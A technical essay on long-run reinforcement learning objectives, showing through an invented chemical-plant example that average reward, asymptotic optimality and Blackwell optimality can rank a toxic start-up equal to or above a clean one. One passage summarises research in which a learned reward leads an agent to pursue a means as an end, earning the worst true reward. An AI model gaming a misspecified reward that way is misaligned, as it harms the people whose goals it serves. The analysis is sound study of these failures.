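# Long-run objectives that ignore finite stretches of catastrophic behaviour

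## Three kinds of long-run objective and the harm each one misses

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies agents which learn to act by collecting rewards. A long-run objective scores such an agent only by what happens as time goes to infinity. Researchers use these objectives for systems with no natural end, such as a power grid or a chemical process. Three kinds are common. Average reward is the reward per step over an unlimited future. Asymptotic optimality requires the agent to eventually do as well as possible from the position it has reached. Eventual satisfaction requires some condition to hold from some point on, regardless of what came before.

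The definitions of all three objectives allow an agent to get a perfect score after a finite period of severe harm. How much this matters depends partly on the harm's lasting effects, which the three kinds of objective score differently.

### A plant with four ways to start up

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. It may depend only on the current state, or on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards so far. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, assume, as most authors do, that rewards are bounded, meaning that there is some number M such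 that every reward lies between −M and M. No single step can therefore be infinitely bad.

In an example with invented numbers, the agent chooses one of four start-up procedures for a chemical plant. Start-up lasts ten steps, and after that the plant runs without any further choices by the agent. The reward is the plant's output, minus a large penalty while toxic gas is escaping.

- Policy A starts the plant slowly and cleanly. It earns 0 for ten steps, then 1 per step for ever.
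- Policy B rushes, and the plant releases toxic gas. It earns −1000 in each of the ten steps, then 1 per step for ever.
- Policy C causes the same release, but the plant settles into a slightly more productive state. It earns −1000 for ten steps, then 1.01.
- Policy D causes the same release and ruins the plant. It earns −1000 for ten steps, then 0 for ever.

Most people would rank A first and D last, and would want a very good reason before they put C above A.

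### Average reward

The average reward, or gain, of a policy is

g = lim (n → ∞) of (1/n) × E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E is the expected value. Some history-dependent policies keep changing their behaviour so that the running average never settles. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, therefore define an upper and a lower version, the highest and lowest levels to which the running average keeps returning. The plant needs no such care. After n steps (for n above 10) the running average of A is 1 − 10/n and that of B is 1 − 10,010/n, so both tend to 1. C tends to 1.01. D has −10,000/n, which tends to 0.

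So A and B tie, and C ranks above both. An engineer told to maximise average reward should choose the toxic release to get one per cent more output. C's total reward catches up with A's only after 1,000,010 steps, or about 114 years if a step lasts an hour. Raising the penalty from 1000 to a billion would delay that point but not change the ranking.

The first k steps of a reward sequence don't affect its long-run average, for any finite k. Suppose two sequences differ only in those steps, and every reward lies between −M and M. Their totals then differ by at most 2kM, so their averages over n steps differ by at most 2kM/n, which goes to zero as n grows.

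Nothing in the argument limits k. Ten steps or ten million, the opening drops out, provided it ends.

Theorists call this property prefix-independence. An objective is prefix-independent if adding, removing or replacing any finite opening part of an infinite run never changes whether the run satisfies it. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) splits the definition into two conditions. A run that satisfies the objective must still satisfy it after its beginning is deleted, and also after another finite beginning is put in front. A threshold on the average meets both conditions. A threshold on total reward generally meets neither, since ten steps at −1000 permanently lower the total. "Never enter a dangerous state" meets the first condition but fails the second, because the new beginning may contain the danger. *Expectation in Stochastic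 Games with Prefix-independent Objectives* (Doyen, Gaba and Guha, 2024) points out that a run can satisfy such a long-run objective while behaving badly for arbitrarily long intervals.

People who work with averages know about this problem. Dewanto and Gallagher call the gain "underselective" because it isn't affected by rewards earned in transient states, which the agent stops revisiting after some time. It therefore gives the same score to policies that behave very differently in those states. Their extreme case is a task that ends. To fit such a task into an infinite model, the modeller adds a final state where the agent stays forever and earns 0. Every stationary policy (one that applies the same rule at every step) then has an average of 0, however well or badly it performs the task.

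Control engineers have the same complaint. In *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024) write that averaging "makes the transients of the system irrelevant", where transients are the behaviour before the system settles down. They conclude that policies that are optimal only on average are not well suited to practice. They and others discuss, as one remedy, breaking ties between policies with the same average by comparing their bias, which adds up the early gains and losses that the average leaves out.

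The average does much better in one setting, where every stationary policy keeps returning to every state. No states are then transient, and Dewanto and Gallagher count the gain, which is this long-run average, as the most selective criterion available. But that comparison covers only fixed policies. A learning agent changes its policy as it goes, so it can misbehave for a thousand steps, switch to the best stationary policy, and finish with exactly the average it would have had by following that policy from the start.

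### Asymptotic optimality

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) consider an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment. It has to explore, so nobody can expect it to act optimally from the first step, and they ask only that it do so in the limit.

The definition compares two values at each moment. Let hₜ be the history before step t. The value V(hₜ) is the expected reward from step t onwards under the agent's own policy. With the usual form of discounting,

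V(hₜ) = (1 − γ) × E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that shrinks the weight of each later reward. Let W(hₜ) be the highest value that any policy could attain from the same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

W(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first n steps goes to zero. The idea is still in use. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe the strong version as "one of the strongest forms of optimality considered in the universal AI literature", and prove that their own agent meets a slightly looser form of it, in which the gap need only shrink to some small ε.

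The benchmark W is the best value attainable from the current history onward. In the plant, no choices remain after step 10, so each position has only one possible future. The best attainable value therefore equals the policy's own value, and the gap is exactly zero from step 11 on. This is true of A, B and C, and also of D, which earns nothing in a ruined plant where no policy could earn anything. All four are therefore asymptotically optimal. Discounting gives the near future more weight than the far future, but it does not help here, because the count restarts from the present at every step and never includes past rewards.

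Lattimore and Hutter remark in their original paper that an agent would count as optimal even if it deliberately walked into a "hell" state it could not escape, and they suspect that no theory of learning can avoid this in environments where mistakes are permanent. Later papers use the term "trap" for a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and from which the best achievable reward is lower than before. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, states that every policy is asymptotically optimal once the agent has fallen into a trap, since no policy outperforms any other there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) make the same point in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, and prove that under certain conditions asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated.

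Cohen and colleagues also contrast asymptotic optimality with a stricter requirement, sublinear regret. Regret is the total reward an agent has lost by a given time compared with a benchmark policy, and it is sublinear if the average loss per step goes to zero. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as is possible from its current situation, whereas an agent with sublinear regret eventually does as well as was possible from the beginning.

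A three-state example from Wang and Si shows how much regret and asymptotic optimality can differ as objectives. The agent starts in one state and has two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the other to a state that gives 0 forever, and the agent has no way of knowing beforehand which is which. Under any policy, expected regret grows in the long run by at least half a point per step in at least one of the two possible worlds. Yet from the second step on, every policy is asymptotically optimal in both worlds.

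Measuring from the beginning does catch D, but it also penalizes A, the clean start-up. The best average attainable from the beginning is C's 1.01, so A falls short by 0.01 per step for ever. Its regret grows without limit, and it fails the standard of sublinear regret. C meets that standard despite its release, because its regret rises to 10,010.1 during start-up and stays there.

### Eventual satisfaction

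Some objectives are conditions that a run either satisfies or does not. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, Fφ means "eventually φ", where φ is a condition on an infinite run. A run satisfies Fφ if the part of the run from some step onwards satisfies φ. For the plant, let φ be "the plant operates at every step". Then Fφ means that from some step onwards the plant operates for ever. A, B and C satisfy this, but D does not.

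Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, build a learning method for goals that mean the same with or without the F in front. They choose these goals because no finite beginning can violate them. That suits an agent which learns in a single unbroken life, as in industrial process control, where nobody can reset the plant after a bad try. (Goals that a finite beginning can violate beyond repair include safety properties, which forbid something from ever happening.)

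Kazemi and colleagues use "prefix-independent" in a weaker sense than Gaba does. A run that satisfies "visit the loading bay at least once" still satisfies it after any beginning is added, but may not after its beginning is deleted, because the deleted part may contain the only visit. Addition is what matters for questions of harm, because a run that satisfies an "eventually" goal such as this one still satisfies it with a catastrophe added at the start, as long as the environment allows the run to continue afterwards.

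| Policy | Steps 1–10 | From step 11 | Total after 1,000 steps | Long-run average | Asymptotically optimal | Eventually runs for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 990 | 1 | yes | yes |
| B | −1000 | 1 | −9,010 | 1 | yes | yes |
| C | −1000 | 1.01 | −9,000.1 | 1.01 | yes | yes |
| D | −1000 | 0 | −10,000 | 0 | yes | no |

### What the harm leaves behind

The two-line proof assumes that the rewards after the opening stay the same. An accident can change those rewards, so it helps to consider three versions of the release.

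In one story, the gas irritates people's eyes and lungs, the wind disperses it, and everybody recovers by the end of start-up. This harm is temporary. In another, the gas blinds three workers and output then returns to normal. This harm is permanent but does not affect later rewards. In the last story, the gas corrodes the equipment and output stops for good, which is a permanent loss of reward.

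Policy B receives ten rewards of −1000 and then rewards of 1 forever, whether the workers recover or stay blind. The average reward is 1 in both cases, and any other quantity computed from these rewards, including the total, is also the same in both. A fix therefore has to start by changing what the reward measures.

Suppose the plant's owners accept this and subtract 0.001 from the reward at every step for the lasting injuries. B's average drops to 0.999, so A beats it, but C still wins with 1.009. Only a deduction above 0.01 per step ranks the clean start-up first, and only if it continues forever. If it stops when the injured workers die, it covers a finite number of steps, and the averages return to their earlier values.

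Only a permanent loss of reward lowers the average, as in D, which falls to 0. Even a fault that reduces reward by a thousandth of a point per step for ever lowers the average more than any finite catastrophe does, so an agent that maximises the average would accept any finite release to prevent such a fault.

Asymptotic optimality misses all three kinds of harm. The limit ignores any finite stretch of time, so it leaves out both the temporary harm and the moment when the workers lost their sight. The ruined plant lowers the benchmark W by the same amount as the agent's own value, because the benchmark restarts from the damaged position.

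Eventual satisfaction never counts temporary harm, and it counts lasting damage only if φ mentions it. For example, "eventually the plant runs for ever" fails in the ruined plant but holds in the plant with three blind workers.

Many theorems in the field rule out permanent loss of reward by assuming that the MDP is communicating, which means that the agent can reach every state from every other under some policy. The best attainable average is then the same from every state. The plant's MDP is not communicating, since there is no way back from D, and a communicating model excludes that kind of ruin. Temporary harm can still occur in a communicating model. The blindness can too, but only if the state does not record it, because otherwise the assumption would imply that some policy could undo it.

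### Catastrophes that never stop but become rare

In the examples so far, the harm ended at some point, but a long-run average can also miss harm that never ends. Suppose the plant is changed so that the agent has a choice at every step. It earns 1 per step except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it causes a release and receives −1000. There are 20 releases in the first million steps and 30 in the first billion, and the total grows without limit. The running average is about 0.98 after a million steps and 0.99997 after a billion, and it tends to 1, the same as for a plant that never releases anything.

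The long-run average misses these releases because the total loss grows more slowly than the number of steps. Prefix-independence does not explain this case, since no finite opening contains all the releases. Wang and Si track the accumulated shortfall below the best possible average. They prove that there is an MDP in which, for any growth rate slower than the number of steps, some policy with an optimal average has a shortfall that outgrows that rate. They write that average-reward optimality "can mask arbitrarily poor transients".

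The releases make the agent fail the strong version of asymptotic optimality, but it still passes the weak version. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap between the best attainable value and the agent's own jumps to about 10 at every release, so it never settles at zero, as the strong version requires. The agent passes the weak version because the gap is close to zero at almost all steps. Lattimore and Hutter deliberately allow a weakly optimal agent to make infinitely many bad mistakes if the share of time it spends on them goes to zero, because they believe an agent must keep exploring to learn what its environment is really like.

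Whether this run satisfies a temporal logic condition also depends on the condition chosen. The run violates "eventually there are no more releases" but satisfies "the plant runs normally again and again, without end."

Gaba studies the window mean payoff, which is stricter than the average. It ignores a finite number of steps at the start, then requires that the average from every later position reach a threshold within a limited number of steps. With a threshold of 0.9 and windows of at most 1,000 steps, the run with releases at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on fails, because 999 good steps cannot make up for one at −1000. Policy B still passes because of the exemption for early steps.

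Rewards of −1000 also model a catastrophe as something the agent survives and can repeat. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead consider the probability of an irreparable accident. They observe that sublinear regret permits arbitrarily many and arbitrarily severe mistakes as long as the average loss per step goes to zero, whereas for an irreparable accident what matters is the total chance that it ever happens. Suppose the chance of such an accident at step t, if none has happened yet, is 1/(t + 1). Over the first 999 steps these chances average about 0.65 per cent, and the average tends to zero as the number of steps grows, but the chance of getting through those 999 steps without an accident is one in a thousand.

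## The case for judging a system by its long-run average

Researchers who favour average reward know that it gives no weight to the start of a run. Dewanto and Gallagher point out this weakness but still recommend the criterion for environments whose states all keep recurring. Supporters argue that the start is a vanishing fraction of the run when a system is built to operate forever, and that discounting, the usual alternative, has worse faults.

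### Tasks without an end and the choice of a discount factor

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives three examples of tasks with no natural end: routing internet packets, managing the stock of a warehouse and controlling the temperature of a data centre. The agent has a single lifetime, with no resets. Total reward is no use as a score here, because a policy that earns 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step both have an infinite total. Dividing by the number of steps solves this, and so does discounting. If no reward exceeds 1, the discounted sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a discount factor γ of 0.99.

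But someone has to choose γ unless the problem determines it. For example, if a robot has a one per cent chance of breaking down for good at every step, whatever it does, its expected total reward is exactly the discounted sum with γ = 0.99. An interest rate can also determine γ. Most problems have no such natural value. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025), which presents a learning algorithm, calls γ "typically unphysical" and adds that researchers who train agents with discounting mostly report total or average reward when they evaluate them.

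The choice of γ can reverse a ranking. In an example from Naik and colleagues, an agent can go left and earn 1 at once, or go right and earn 2 later. If both routes return to the same choice after five steps, and the 2 arrives on the fifth, going right averages 0.4 per step and going left averages 0.2. A discounting agent compares 1 with 2γ⁴, so it always goes left if γ is below about 0.84.

Every finite MDP has a critical discount factor, above which the best discounted policy also has the highest long-run average reward. This critical value depends on how the environment works, which a learning agent does not yet know. Dewanto and Gallagher found a critical value of about 0.83 in a small navigation task. A standard algorithm settled on worse policies when the discount factor was below that value and learned more slowly when it was above. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms become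 unstable as the discount factor approaches 1, so a designer who sets it high to be safe makes instability more likely.

Dewanto and Gallagher also ask whether it is ethical to run a suboptimal policy for ever because somebody chose the wrong criterion. In the plant from the previous section, an operator who picks the clean start-up A over the slightly more productive C permanently gives up some output. If the rewards measured everything that matters, including what happened to the workers, C would be the better choice over a long enough future, and anyone who judges by the average assumes that the future is long enough.

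### Whether discounting defines an optimisation problem

Naik and colleagues' main argument is more formal. An optimisation problem needs an objective function, which gives each candidate a single number. Discounting instead gives each policy a separate number for every starting state. A policy is usually called optimal if its number is the highest from every state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can store a separate table entry for each state, but large problems have far too many states for that. Designers therefore use function approximation, a formula or neural network with a limited number of parameters, which can represent only some of the possible policies.

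In an example with invented numbers, a controller must use the same setting in cold and hot weather. Setting 1 has a discounted value of 10 starting from a cold day and 4 starting from a hot one, while setting 2 has 6 and 8. A table could treat the two kinds of weather separately and do at least as well as both settings from either start. But neither of the controller's settings is better from both starts, so the definition gives only a partial order and does not identify a best setting. The long-run average avoids this problem because, under mild conditions, a policy's average is the same from every starting state.

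An easy reply is to pick a starting state, or assign a probability to each possible one, and rank policies by their discounted value from there. Many algorithms do this, and it gives every policy a single number. Naik and colleagues reject the idea because it gives "undue importance to the early part of an agent's lifetime". They argue that the agent may never see its starting state again, so that state deserves no special treatment.

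The paper's title is correct about the state-by-state definition, but discounting does define an optimisation problem once somebody fixes a starting point. The remaining dispute is over the view that the early part of a system's life should not count for more, which the mathematics does not establish. The plant's gas escapes during the start-up phase, and that matters even though the plant never returns to that phase.

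Naik and colleagues also show that two more natural ways to get a single number lead back to the average. One is to weight each starting state by the share of time that the policy spends there in the long run. If the start is drawn with those weights, every later step has the same expected reward g, so the discounted value is

g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1 − γ).

For any γ, the policy with the highest weighted value then also has the highest average. The other way is to multiply the discounted value by 1 − γ and let γ approach 1, which again gives g.

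Recent papers repeat the argument. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), a study of algorithms that set prices, cites the partial order of Naik and colleagues to explain its average-reward objective. Kazemi and colleagues also restate the argument, and object that discounted solutions are sensitive to where the agent starts. Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, write that discounting gives early costs more weight, while the average weights all times equally. That is a fair description of any finite stretch of T steps, where each step has weight 1/T, but this weight goes to zero as T grows.

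Arda and Eryilmaz also have a technical reason for working with the average directly. Known guarantees for discounted algorithms get worse with powers of 1/(1 − γ), up to the fifth power for some methods. At γ = 0.99 the fifth power is ten billion, so a designer cannot get a useful guarantee about the average by pushing γ towards 1. Their results assume that every policy keeps returning to every state, the setting where ignoring the start is easiest to defend.

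### Human preferences as long-run averages

Average reward also appears in research on AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, AAAI 2026) uses it to define human preferences, so that a person prefers whichever of two policies has the higher average reward. The paper studies what goes wrong when a learned reward function rewards means as if they were ends. For example, an assistant might see Alice choose vegetables for her health and conclude that she enjoys the taste.

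Marklund and colleagues use a model with three states. Each step gives a reward of 0 in the common state, −1 in an intermediate state, and a large amount M in a goal state. The agent can reach the goal only through the intermediate state, and after each visit to the goal it spends a long time back in the common state. Suppose the learned reward function wrongly assigns M/20 to each step in the intermediate state. A round trip then gives a learned reward of M + M/20. If the trip takes more than 21 steps, the agent gets a higher average learned reward by staying in the intermediate state forever. Its true average reward is then −1, the lowest possible, which they call severe misalignment.

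A long-run average detects this failure well because the failure never stops. The policies in the paper are fixed rules, so none of them can stay in the intermediate state for a million steps and then start behaving well. A learning agent could, since the model lets it leave that state at any step. By the same definition, a person would be indifferent between that agent and one that had behaved well throughout.

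### What recovery costs

Most theorems about learning under average reward assume that recovery is always possible. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difficulty of recovery by the diameter D of an MDP. The fastest policy for getting from one state to another takes some expected number of steps, and D is the largest such number over all pairs of states. An MDP is called communicating if D is finite.

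The best attainable average in a communicating MDP is the same from every state because the diameter is finite. Suppose it were 1 from state X but only 0.8 from state Y. An agent in Y could travel to X and then follow the best policy from there. The journey takes a finite number of steps on average, so, like the plant's toxic release, it has no effect on the long-run average. The agent can therefore average 1 from Y too.

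Many results need only a weakly communicating MDP, which may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. Among the remaining states, the agent can still recover its position after any mistake, but not the reward it lost along the way.

The assumption also restricts what a state can record, as the case of the blinded workers showed. Kazemi and colleagues run into this problem when they attach a finite memory of past events to the environment, because the combination may not be communicating even if the environment is. They construct a memory that avoids the problem for the goals they study.

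If an environment has a finite diameter, an agent that starts out knowing nothing about it can learn with sublinear regret. UCRL2, an algorithm by Jaksch and colleagues, keeps a set of all the MDPs that are plausible given its observations so far. It picks the one with the highest achievable average reward and follows the best policy for that MDP. The agent then either earns a high reward or gathers observations that rule the MDP out. This optimism makes the agent try whatever it has not yet tried, including actions that turn out to be harmful.

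With S states, A actions per state and rewards between 0 and 1, Jaksch and colleagues prove that the regret after T steps is at most

34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Apart from the logarithm, this grows with the square root of T, so the loss per step goes to zero.

### What a square-root bound allows

If the constant in such a guarantee is 1, regret after T steps is at most √T, so the agent may lose up to 1,000 units of reward over 1,000,000 steps. It meets the bound at one million steps equally well if it loses 0.001 at every step, if it earns 0 instead of 1 for the first 1,000 steps and makes no mistakes afterwards, or if all its failures come in the last 1,000 steps.

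A √T bound on total loss is stricter if it holds at every T. After 1,000 steps it allows a total loss of only about 32, which rules out the disastrous opening. If the bound is c√T, theposited constant c determines how long an opening can go wrong, because the agent may lose 1 at every step for the first c² steps. That is one step when c is 1 and a million steps when c is 1,000.

The constant also grows with the range of rewards. In the plant without policy C, rewards run from −1000 to 1, so the bound becomes 1,001√T. Policy B loses 10,010 units to its release, which exceeds the bound during start-up but is within it from step 100 onwards. By step 1,000,000 the bound would allow a hundred such releases.

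A wrong action can also take the agent to a bad part of the environment, from which it may need up to D steps, on average, to get back, and it has to try many actions to learn which are wrong. Jaksch and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is some MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D in which expected regret after T steps is at least 0.015 × √(D × S × A × T), provided S and A are at least 10 and T and D are large enough. With ten states, ten actions and a diameter of 100, this lower bound is 1,500 units of reward after a million steps. With a diameter of 10,000, it is 15,000.

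The upper bound for UCRL2 is much weaker. For the same environment with a diameter of 100, and at 99 per cent confidence, it allows the loss of all reward for roughly the first 360 billion steps. This worst-case figure is a poor guide to how UCRL2 usually performs, but it means the bound gives an operator no guarantee about performance during those steps.

Later work has greatly improved the guarantees. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, replace the diameter with the span, the largest difference the starting state can make to total reward under an optimal policy. The span is never larger than the diameter and can be finite when the diameter is not. They also compare algorithms by their burn-in cost, the number of steps before the guarantee reaches the best possible rate.

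With ten states, ten actions and a span of 10, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the algorithm in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) has a burn-in of 10⁷⁰ steps, compared with one million for that of Zamir and colleagues. They also prove that the regret bound of any algorithm that is not given the span in advance must include an extra term, of at least the order of the span squared times the number of states times the number of actions. This term quadruples when the span doubles, however long the agent runs.

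Losses can also come late. UCRL2 keeps to one policy until it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) criticises such algorithms because their periods of suboptimal play grow exponentially in length. An agent may behave well for a long time and then follow a bad policy for longer than it ever did early in learning.

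Wang and Si use a construction that makes the point even more vividly. To prove that sublinear expected regret is possible in weakly communicating MDPs, they run a learning algorithm in periods that double in length, and at the start of each period the agent discards everything it has learned. If learning about the plant involves a release, the agent may cause one in every period, for ever. Its average is still optimal. (Wang and Si add a separate score, the transient value, for early losses.)

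### A choice the agent makes only once

The guarantees depend on the assumption that mistakes are reversible. In Wang and Si's three-state example from the previous section, a single choice between a reward of 1 for ever and 0 for ever is enough to break them.

Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first action. Its expected long-run average is p if the first action is the good one and 1 − p if the second is. The smaller of these is at most one half, whereas an agent that knew the right action would average 1. Every policy therefore loses at least half the attainable average in the worse of the two worlds. Tossing a fair coin gives an expected average of exactly one half in both worlds, while always taking the same action gives an average of 0 in one of them.

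Intelligence and patience don't help, because the agent learns which action was right only when it is too late to use that knowledge. Over a million steps, the expected loss in the worse world is at least 500,000, while a square-root bound with constant 1 allows only 1,000.

Now add an optional way back to the start from each of the two end states, and let it take N steps. The MDP becomes communicating. An agent that chooses wrongly can return and take the other action, at a cost of about N units in total. If N is 100, the mistake hardly matters over a million steps. If N is a million, the agent is no better off in that time than it was with no way back. The theorems treat the two cases alike, since both diameters are finite, and the difference shows up only in the constant. (How many real situations offer a way back at all is a separate question.)

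Changing the benchmark can give a sublinear bound without any assumption about recovery. Zamir and colleagues also study γ-regret, which compares the agent's reward at each step with 1 − γ times the best discounted value attainable from the state it has reached. Like asymptotic optimality, this measure uses the agent's current state as its starting point, so the ruined plant's lost output adds nothing to policy D's γ-regret. Jaksch and colleagues had already objected to a similar measure. With γ = 0, they point out, an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward has no regret, even if it never goes near the states with the best rewards.

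## Ranking equally good long-run policies by their early losses

An operator who ranks policies mainly by their long-run average can still use early losses to choose between policies with the same average. Theorists worked out several ways to do this in the 1960s. *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC* (2021), a control-engineering paper, describes a hierarchy in which policies are ranked first by average reward, with stricter criteria used to break ties.

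In the plant, the clean start-up A and the toxic start-up B both average 1 per step, so their early losses determine the ranking, and A ranks higher. Policy C causes the same release as B but then earns 1.01 per step. Because C's long-run average is higher than A's, no criterion in the hierarchy ranks A above C.

### Bias

The bias of a policy is the total by which its rewards exceed or fall short of its own long-run average g:

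h = E[(r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + (r₃ − g) + …].

During the ten start-up steps, A earns 0 per step against an average of 1, so its bias is −10. B falls short of that average by 1,001 per step, so its bias is −10,010. After step 10, both earn exactly their average and the sums stop changing. A policy is bias optimal if it has the highest attainable average and, among the policies with that average, the highest bias. If A and B are the only options, A is bias optimal. Its bias is higher by 10,000, which is the full penalty for the release.

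*Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* (2022) treats bias optimality as a discounted problem with a discount factor of exactly 1. Subtracting the best attainable average at every step keeps the total finite.

Biases are comparable only between policies with equal averages, because each policy's bias is measured against its own average. Policy D, which ruins the plant, has a bias of −10,000. This is slightly better than B's, because the ruined plant earns nothing for ever and so does not fall short of D's average of 0.

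Ranking by bias also penalises catastrophes that never stop but become rarer. A plant that releases gas at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on still averages 1, but each release lowers the sum by 1,001. The 20 releases in the first million steps bring the sum to −20,020, and it keeps falling without limit. Any policy with the same average and a finite bias ranks higher.

Bias still doesn't count harm that the reward leaves out, such as the workers' blindness, but it does count that harm once the reward includes it. Suppose the owners subtract 0.001 per hourly step for the 50 years that the workers live with their injuries. B's bias falls by a further 438, while the long-run average doesn't change because the deduction eventually ends.

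### What happens as the discount factor approaches 1

Discounting leads to the same order of priorities if the discount factor γ moves towards 1. Split each reward into the long-run average g and the deviation from it. The g parts have a discounted total of g/(1 − γ). The discounted total of the deviations approaches their plain total, which is the bias. A policy's discounted value is therefore

V(γ) = g/(1 − γ) + h + e(γ),

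where the error e(γ) goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Mathematicians call this a Laurent expansion. In an example from *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), γ is 0.99 and the average reward is 1, so the average contributes 1/0.01 = 100 to the value of every state. For policy A the bias brings this down to 90, and the exact value is 90.4.

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies the average's contribution by 100 and leaves the bias as it was.

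| Policy | Average | Bias | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.9999 | Value at γ = 0.9999999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −10 | 90 | 9,990 | 9,999,990 |
| B | 1 | −10,010 | −9,471 | −5 | 9,989,990 |
| C | 1.01 | −10,010.1 | −9,470 | 94 | 10,089,990 |
| D | 0 | −10,000 | −9,562 | −9,996 | −10,000 |

A stays ahead of B in every column, and its lead approaches 10,000. C trails A until γ is very close to 1 and then overtakes it.

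*When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) proves a bound that explains the switch. A policy has a bias for each starting state, and the span of the bias is the difference between the highest and lowest. The discounted value differs from g/(1 − γ) by at most this span. Early losses can therefore shift a policy's value only by a limited amount, while the effect of any difference in average reward g grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

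Some policies have the same average and the same bias. To separate them, Arthur Veinott introduced a family of criteria in 1969 that use the finer terms inside e(γ). A policy with value V* is n-discount optimal if

lim (γ → 1) of (V*(γ) − V(γ)) / (1 − γ)ⁿ ≥ 0

for the value V of every other policy and for every starting state. The number n can be −1, 0, 1 and so on. With n = −1 the difference is multiplied by 1 − γ, so only the averages survive in the limit, and the criterion is the long-run average. With n = 0 it is bias optimality.

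The timing of a loss begins to matter at n = 1. Suppose two start-up procedures each cause a single gas release with a loss of 1,000 and differ only in when it happens, at step 1 or step 10. Their averages and biases are equal. The procedure with the later release has a discounted return that is higher by 1000 × (1 − γ⁹), or about 9,000 × (1 − γ) for γ near 1, so it ranks higher at n = 1. This finer criterion therefore favours postponing a harm of fixed size, even though the delay does not help the people who breathe the gas.

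### Blackwell optimality

David Blackwell proposed the strictest criterion of this kind in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted value from every state for all discount factors above some number below 1. Veinott showed that this is the same as being n-discount optimal for every n, and Dewanto and Gallagher report that n equal to the number of states is enough. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) lowers the required n to roughly the square root of the number of states, with a further factor that depends on the size of the rewards.

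Every finite MDP has a Blackwell optimal policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. The discounted value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two such values is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either always zero or zero at only finitely many points. A finite MDP has finitely many fixed deterministic policies, so their ranking changes at only finitely many values of γ. Above the largest of these values, the top-ranked policy stays the same and is Blackwell optimal.

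In the plant, as the discount factor rises, the ranking of the policies changes for the last time at about 0.999999, where C overtakes A as the best policy. C, the toxic start-up, stays best at every higher discount factor and is therefore Blackwell optimal.

Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, warn that the proof does not carry over to risk-sensitive criteria, which can give bad outcomes extra weight and so might appeal to an operator worried about rare disasters. Under these criteria, the best discounted policy usually changes over time, so the set of candidates is no longer finite. A weaker version of the result still holds.

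The discount factor γ at which the ranking of policies last changes can be much closer to 1 than it is in the plant example. Allamigeon and colleagues cite MDPs with n states in which this γ makes 1/(1 − γ) on the order of 2^(n/3), or about a billion for 90 states. The running time of standard algorithms grows with 1/(1 − γ).

Small errors in the calculation can also change the ranking. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) studies an agent that can collect a tiny reward where it stands or walk a long way to a large one. The paper shows that even with a suitable discount factor, a policy with nearly the best value may not have the best long-run average, let alone be Blackwell optimal. The plant has the same problem. At γ = 0.9999991, the values of A and C are both above 1.1 million and differ by about 0.1 per cent, so a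 program with an error of that size could return either, and might spare the workers only by chance.

### Comparing running totals

The overtaking criterion compares undiscounted total rewards as time passes. A policy is overtaking optimal if, for each rival and any positive margin, however small, there is a time after which its total reward never trails the rival's by more than that margin. A overtakes B at the first step and stays ahead, and C overtakes A after 1,000,010 steps.

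Economists have used this criterion widely, but sometimes no policy meets it. Jonsson (2017), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems*, gives a simple example in which one choice yields the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, ... and the other yields c, 2, 0, 2, 0, .... The first choice's lead in total reward alternates between 2 − c and −c. If c lies between 0 and 2, the lead keeps changing sign, so neither choice is overtaking optimal.

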